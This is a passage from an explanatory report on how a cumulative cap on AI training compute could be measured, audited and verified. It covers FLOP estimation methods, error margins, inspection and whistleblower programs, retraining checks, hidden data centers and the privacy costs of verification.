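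Forensic accounting could connect sites that share a buyer, even when nobody has seen any traffic between them. Large projects need chips worth millions or billions of dollars, as well as buildings and staff, and a private company would find it hard to hide purchases on that scale. Auditors could examine organizations suspected of buying compute without declaring it, much as banking investigators look for large deposits split into smaller ones.

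Whistleblower programs benefit from the same spread of activity, because many sites need more people to install and maintain them than one data center does, and each of those people could report the project. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and protects them against retaliation. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would apply this approach to violations of chip export rules, and Rahman suggests a parallel program for unauthorized training. Such a program would work with the chips already in use, but it would do little against a foreign government, whose employees may be unable or afraid to report to another country.

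As an example of short-notice inspections, Rahman cites those the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities. He advises inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue after losing one site.

Most of these measures help find hardware rather than add up FLOP. An inspector who finds one of ten equal sites has found a tenth of the computation, but a cap would have to count the computation at all ten. Rahman expects that evidence from one site could expose the rest. The model's weights would help less, because they combine the training done at every site without showing how much each one did.

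## Can a running total be measured and verified?

To keep a running total, an authority needs a figure for every computation that counts and some assurance that none is missing. Developers have to estimate these figures. From the estimates, the authority can easily distinguish a model trained with 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 10^26, but to enforce a cap of 10^26 it must also distinguish 9×10^25 from 1.1×10^26, which is much harder.

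### Two ways to estimate a run's compute

The hardware method is the one in the European Commission's guidelines, which multiplies the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilization (the share of that speed the developer achieves). The parameter method is the approximation that gave DeepSeek-V3's total:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters in use and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

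Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. The simple formula leaves out the computation that relates a text's tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Only about 5 percent of Llama's training used very long texts, so the gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on them.

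Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for this model. If they had all run for 68 days at 40 percent utilization, the hardware method would give the same total:

16,384 × (68 × 86,400 seconds) × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Utilization usually lies between 20 and 60 percent. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilization, could conclude only that the run used between 1.9×10^25 and 5.7×10^25 FLOP.

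The parameter method requires a developer to reveal the model's size and the amount of training data, which many companies treat as secrets. The hardware method uses chip counts and running times, which are less sensitive and which a cloud provider can confirm. But these don't show what the chips were doing, so the method can't separate work that counts toward the cap from work that doesn't.

When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the official figure. For estimates of 10^25 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP, that is 1.18×10^25. The official figure is then within about 18 percent of either estimate, but it could be further from the true value because both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

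The study's annex prescribes the harmonic mean instead, which lies closer to the lower figure. The choice of mean hardly matters when the estimates are 1.4 times apart, but either mean can reward a false report. Suppose a run took 10^26 FLOP. The developer reports the hardware figure honestly, because its cloud provider could contradict a false one, but claims 2.5×10^25 by the parameter method. The geometric mean is 5×10^25 and the harmonic mean 4×10^25, so the false figure cuts the count by at least half. Under a cap, it would be safer to count the higher figure until the developer explains the gap. The study suggests treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, which is far too lenient for a cap.

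Erben and colleagues would also exempt minor operations from detailed tracking if together they take less than 20 percent of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. They chose 20 percent because it is slightly more than the 18 percent error that remains after averaging. But an exemption can only lower the count, while estimation errors can raise or lower it. If the exempt operations are also left out of the total, a developer under a cap of 10^26 FLOP could use nearly 1.25×10^26.

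### How errors add up

Errors in separate runs partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose a developer carries out *n* runs of equal size, and the typical error in each estimate is 30 percent, the margin the European Commission accepts. The typical error in the total is then:

*e* = 30% × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) / *n*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if every estimate is wrong by the same proportion.

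| Number of runs | Independent errors (*ρ* = 0) | Partly shared errors (*ρ* = 0.5) | Same error every time (*ρ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| 9 | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| 25 | 6% | 22% | 30% |
| 100 | 3% | 21% | 30% |

One company's errors are unlikely to be independent from run to run, because it probably uses the same software and utilization assumption every time. Under a cap, it also gains by choosing the lower figure when in doubt. Even independent errors barely cancel when one run dominates the total. If a developer uses 8×10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 10^24 for each of ten later runs, the typical error in the total is still about 27 percent.

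One advantage of a constant bias is that a single careful audit can reveal it. If inspectors measure one run closely and find that the company's method undercounts it by 30 percent, they can correct every earlier entry that used the same method.

The authority needs a safety margin to allow for random errors. If the typical error is 10 percent, it could stop developers at a reported total of 8.4×10^25 FLOP. A developer whose true total had reached the cap of 10^26 would then have only about a 5 percent chance of reporting less than the stopping point. However, an honest developer with accurate records would lose 16 percent of its allowance.

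### Operations at different precision

Chips can store numbers in formats of different lengths. A typical chip performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers (FP8) as on 16-bit numbers (FP16), but each operation is less exact. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, because models trained in different formats perform almost equally well when trained with the same number of operations.

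Davidad's lineage rule instead converts each operation into "standard FLOPs". The last column below shows how many raw operations would use up a cap of 10^26 standard FLOPs.

| Format | Weight per multiplication | Raw operations under a cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| NF4 (4-bit) | 0.7 | 1.43×10^26 |
| FP8 | 1.0 | 1.00×10^26 |
| FP16 | 1.2 | 8.3×10^25 |
| FP32 | 1.3 | 7.7×10^25 |
| FP64 | 1.33 | 7.5×10^25 |

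Davidad calls the weights negotiable and would like to base them on evidence, such as training runs that differ only in their number format. The Diffusion Rule multiplied a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives an FP16 operation twice the weight of an FP8 one. That makes sense for measuring how powerful a chip is, but in a training total it would let a developer who switched to FP8 perform twice as many operations under the same cap, and probably train a considerably better model.

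The number format also affects the hardware estimate. If a developer trains in FP8 but reports the chip's peak speed for FP16, the estimate is half what it should be. When several programs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the shortest format. This may overstate the total, but it doesn't leave out any work.

The study makes an odd exception for BitNet, a type of model that replaces most multiplications with simple additions. Because additions use much less energy, the study suggests lowering the factor of 6 in the parameter formula to as little as 0.16. At 0.16, a run that would otherwise count as 10^26 FLOP would count as about 2.7×10^24. This doesn't fit the study's own rule of counting all operations equally, since an addition is still an operation however little energy it uses. Under a cap, the exception would give developers a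 strong reason to switch to BitNet, whether or not switching made their models less capable.

### Failed runs and missing figures

In a training cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes. After a failure, the developer may have to reload the last saved weights and repeat some of the work. The hardware method counts this repeated work, while the parameter method counts each planned token only once. The difference is usually small. During Llama 3's training, failures every three hours reduced utilization by an estimated 1 percent.

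Abandoned runs are a bigger problem for an auditor. Even if a rule excludes them from the total, the developer should have to keep a record of each one and its last saved weights. Otherwise it could declare a run a failure, leave it out of the total, and later resume training from the same weights. For very large clusters, Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the number of chips, the utilization and the running time, because separate logs for 100,000 chips would be unwieldy. Averages are enough to estimate the total, but they could hide a side project that used a few percent of the cluster.

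Little is publicly known about how much compute went into the frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. It projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of about 10 to 80. This projection extrapolates earlier trends and is not a count of actual 2026 models.

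Records for older models also have gaps. For 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models. Coverage is worse further from the frontier. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met the criteria for the notable-models list that the projections are based on. An authority with a low cap would therefore have to ask many developers for unpublished figures.

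### Checking a declared run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, divides verification into checking the uses of compute that a developer declares and finding those it doesn't. A cumulative cap also requires establishing how much compute each developer or model had used before the rule began.

Developers who want to cheat will do so in whichever way inspectors are worst at detecting. If inspectors catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 40 percent of hidden data centers, a violator will hide a data center and face about a 40 percent chance of detection. Under a cumulative cap, a developer could also commit small violations of each kind, so that no single one looks serious.

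Inspectors can add a third estimate, based on the electricity bill, to the first two. Suppose each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, and the data center used 30 million kilowatt-hours. That is 30 million chip-hours, or about 4.3×10^25 FLOP for H100s at 40 percent utilization. If the developer declared 2×10^25 FLOP, it would have to explain the difference. The check works only if the electricity figure comes from someone other than the developer.

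A cloud provider's records are another independent source, and they show the most computation a customer could have done. Erben and colleagues point out that around 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign cooperation or voluntary disclosure to get these records. The records are weaker evidence when the provider and the developer are closely connected or are the same company.

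Repeating parts of a training run provides much stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues trace this idea partly to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the code and the training data. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training on trusted chips, and compares each result with the next set of saved weights. The two should match only approximately, because large computations rarely run exactly the same way twice.

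Repeating the training from the developer's records could reveal an undeclared earlier model. Suppose a developer claims to have started from random weights but secretly started from a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP. It would have to invent the intermediate weights, and repeating the declared training should not reproduce them. However, researchers have found ways to fake such records, and inspectors would need further tests to catch the fakes.

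If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and the inspector repeats *k* of them, the chance of including at least one false interval is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5 percent of the intervals are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If a run of 10^26 FLOP is divided into 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 of them takes 6×10^24 FLOP, or about 175 days on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization. Dividing it into 10,000 intervals cuts this to less than 18 days, but the developer must store ten times as many copies of the weights.

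Regulators could also use scaling laws to flag models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, which might mean the developer under-reported it. This method needs no secret information and works on any model that inspectors can test. But if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer who declared 3.3×10^25 FLOP for a model that performs like one trained with 10^26 might just have algorithms that are a year ahead. Regulators could therefore use the result to justify further questions, but not to decide how much compute to add to the total.

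### Finding undeclared work

Undeclared work can take place in a data center that inspectors know about or in one they don't. For known data centers, the authority can estimate how much computing the chips could have done and subtract what the owner has declared:

*unexplained compute* = *estimated capacity* − *declared use*

Subtracting declared compute from a data center's estimated capacity turns a modest uncertainty about capacity into a very large one about unexplained compute. For example, a data center with 20,000 H100s might declare 2.1×10^26 FLOP for one year. At 40 percent utilization, its capacity is about 2.5×10^26 FLOP, which leaves 4×10^25 unexplained. The unexplained amount would be only about 8×10^24 at 35 percent utilization, but about 7×10^25 at 45 percent.

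Baker and colleagues describe devices that would reduce this uncertainty. Power meters and similar sensors could show that the chips are working harder than the declared jobs require. Network taps could record samples of the data passing between chips, for comparison with what a declared job should produce. The group expects these methods to work best where a small undeclared fraction of computing is acceptable. But a company with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.2×10^27 FLOP in a year, so inspectors who accounted for 95 percent of its computing could still miss about 6×10^25 FLOP, which is more than half of a 10^26 FLOP cap.

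To look for hidden data centers, the authority can track chips through a registry with location checks, supplemented by manufacturers' reports of large sales. Public announcements help identify the biggest owners. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which at 40 percent utilization could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over eight days. But such figures show only how much computing a company could do.

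A reporting rule also needs a low enough threshold. The revoked US executive order covered clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that threshold could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Employees may notice violations that the instruments miss. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and leave out many others who would know about a large project. Suppose each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation. The chance of at least one report is 94 percent with 287 insiders, but 18 percent with 20 carefully chosen ones. The number of insiders may also fall as AI does more of the work.

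An employee who knows about one training run may not know the company's total. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly. An engineer could then notice that a run from last spring is missing from the declarations, even without knowing about any other runs.

### The opening balance

Past use is the hardest part of the total to verify because it happened before inspectors could measure it, on chips without secure meters. Developers may have deleted their logs, and surviving logs may have been altered. Some staff have left, and some chips have been resold or scrapped.

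Suppose the only surviving evidence of a customer's past compute use is an invoice for 10,000 H100s over 200 days. At 20 percent utilization, the customer performed about 3.4×10^25 FLOP, and at 60 percent about 1.03×10^26. Under a cap of 10^26, it has about two-thirds of its allowance left in the first case and has already exceeded the cap in the second. If the estimate is used as the opening balance, any error in it stays in the running total for as long as the old use counts.

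A company gains from understating its past use if the authority deducts that use from its allowance, and from overstating it if the authority grants new allowances in proportion to past use. Inspectors should therefore distrust evidence of low use under the first rule and evidence of high use under the second.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to reconstruct past production. South Africa enriched uranium for years without international inspection before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In 1993 it disclosed that it had built and dismantled six bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency had to judge whether the country had declared all its weapons-grade uranium, so its inspectors compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the remaining material. The figures did not balance at first, but after further work the agency concluded that the declared amount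 was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

Uranium makes this possible because it doesn't disappear. Enrichment separates uranium into a product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and waste that contains little of it:

*F* × *x*_F = *P* × *x*_P + *W* × *x*_W

The amount of enriched uranium a plant made can be calculated from the mass of the original uranium and the share of uranium-235 in the original uranium, the product and the waste. If a plant used 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) to make a 90 percent product, waste containing 0.3 percent would mean it made about 460 kilograms, and waste containing 0.4 percent would mean about 350 kilograms. Inspectors can measure the waste years later, but a small measurement error could hide enough material for a bomb.

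Computation leaves no comparable trace. A chip that has trained a frontier model looks much like one that served web pages, and the model's weights don't show how many operations produced them. South Africa had also given up its nuclear weapons and wanted to prove it, while an AI company under a cap would gain from an incomplete account of its past compute use. However, the AI record covers only a few years, and chip invoices, cloud bills and former employees can help reconstruct it.

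The authority could start from the highest plausible figure and let the company lower it with evidence. In the invoice example, it would assume 60 percent utilization unless the company produced convincing logs. This gives companies a reason to keep their records, but it penalizes those that deleted them for ordinary reasons. Governments could also ask companies now to deposit digital fingerprints of their existing logs. A fingerprint doesn't reveal a log's contents, but it stops matching if anyone changes the log. It can't prove that the log was accurate to begin with, so the deposits would be most useful if made before companies know which figures would benefit them.

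### Which methods are ready

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) called for further work in several areas, including how an adversary might evade inspections and how to develop tamper-proof hardware that protects privacy. Baker and colleagues still listed both as open problems a year later. They consider whistleblower programs almost ready to use, but expect violators to be able to get around the technical methods until there has been substantial progress.

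| Method | What it can show | Evidence of past use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Inconsistent declarations | Yes, if records survive | Usable now |
| Cloud records | The most a customer could have computed | Yes, if the provider kept them | Exist, but regulators may lack access |
| Chip registry | Who owns enough chips for a large run | Partial, from sales records | Proposed |
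| Metering in chips | What each chip did | None before installation | Partial versions with weak security |
| Network taps and power sensors | Undeclared work in known data centers | None before installation | Designs |
| Retraining samples | Whether a declared run happened as claimed | Only if weights, data and code survive | Research method that developers can still fool |
| Unusual performance | Possible undercounting | Yes, for any surviving model | Usable now, but imprecise |
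| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden runs and false records | Yes, from current and former staff | Usable now, but reliability is unclear |

Metering inside the chips would provide the most detailed record. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could log the chip's work and sign the log. Developers have released a limited version of such signed records. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's related security features, and a flaw in the hardware often can't be repaired. If such a flaw meant replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, it would cost $120 billion.

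Under MIRI's draft treaty, as Scher and colleagues describe it, member states would first locate existing chips by combining mandatory reports with sales records, electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because few companies make them. They would also monitor what the chips do, starting with whether they are running an existing model or training a new one. The United States and China could each check the other's compliance independently.

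The scheme avoids most of the opening-balance problem. The treaty gives every existing model the same limit for each further run, so inspectors need to know only that a model existed before the treaty, not how much compute went into it. They still have to find the old chips, and Scher and colleagues warn that verification may become harder or impossible if hardware spreads while governments delay.

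### The cost in secrecy and intrusion

The most informative checks also expose the most valuable secrets. To repeat part of a training run, an inspector needs the model's weights, its code and some of its training data. A rival who stole these could use the model without paying to train it.

Baker and colleagues propose running these checks in a small data center that both sides help to secure. The inspector supplies and guards the chips, while the developer controls the building and what information leaves it. The data center would output only a short answer, such as pass or fail. For a cumulative cap, this could be a single FLOP figure. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried something similar in a small pilot with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined, using security features in chips to run confidential safety tests.

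A power sensor or network tap used for monitoring could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage, so both sides would have to agree on a simple design, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample. Even then, inspectors might need to install millions of them. A list of data centers could also help an enemy choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

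Some proposed chips would stop working unless an inspector confirmed that their owner was following the rules. These chips would enforce a cap as well as measure use, but whoever controlled the confirmations could shut down a rival's computing for reasons unrelated to the cap. Requiring several parties to agree before withholding confirmation would reduce this danger.

The number of people who have to accept this intrusion depends on the cap. Baker and colleagues study only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves out ordinary companies and households. That scope suits a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would take eight years to reach. The same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so a cap that low would require inspectors to monitor much smaller clusters, whose owners have less money to spend on compliance.
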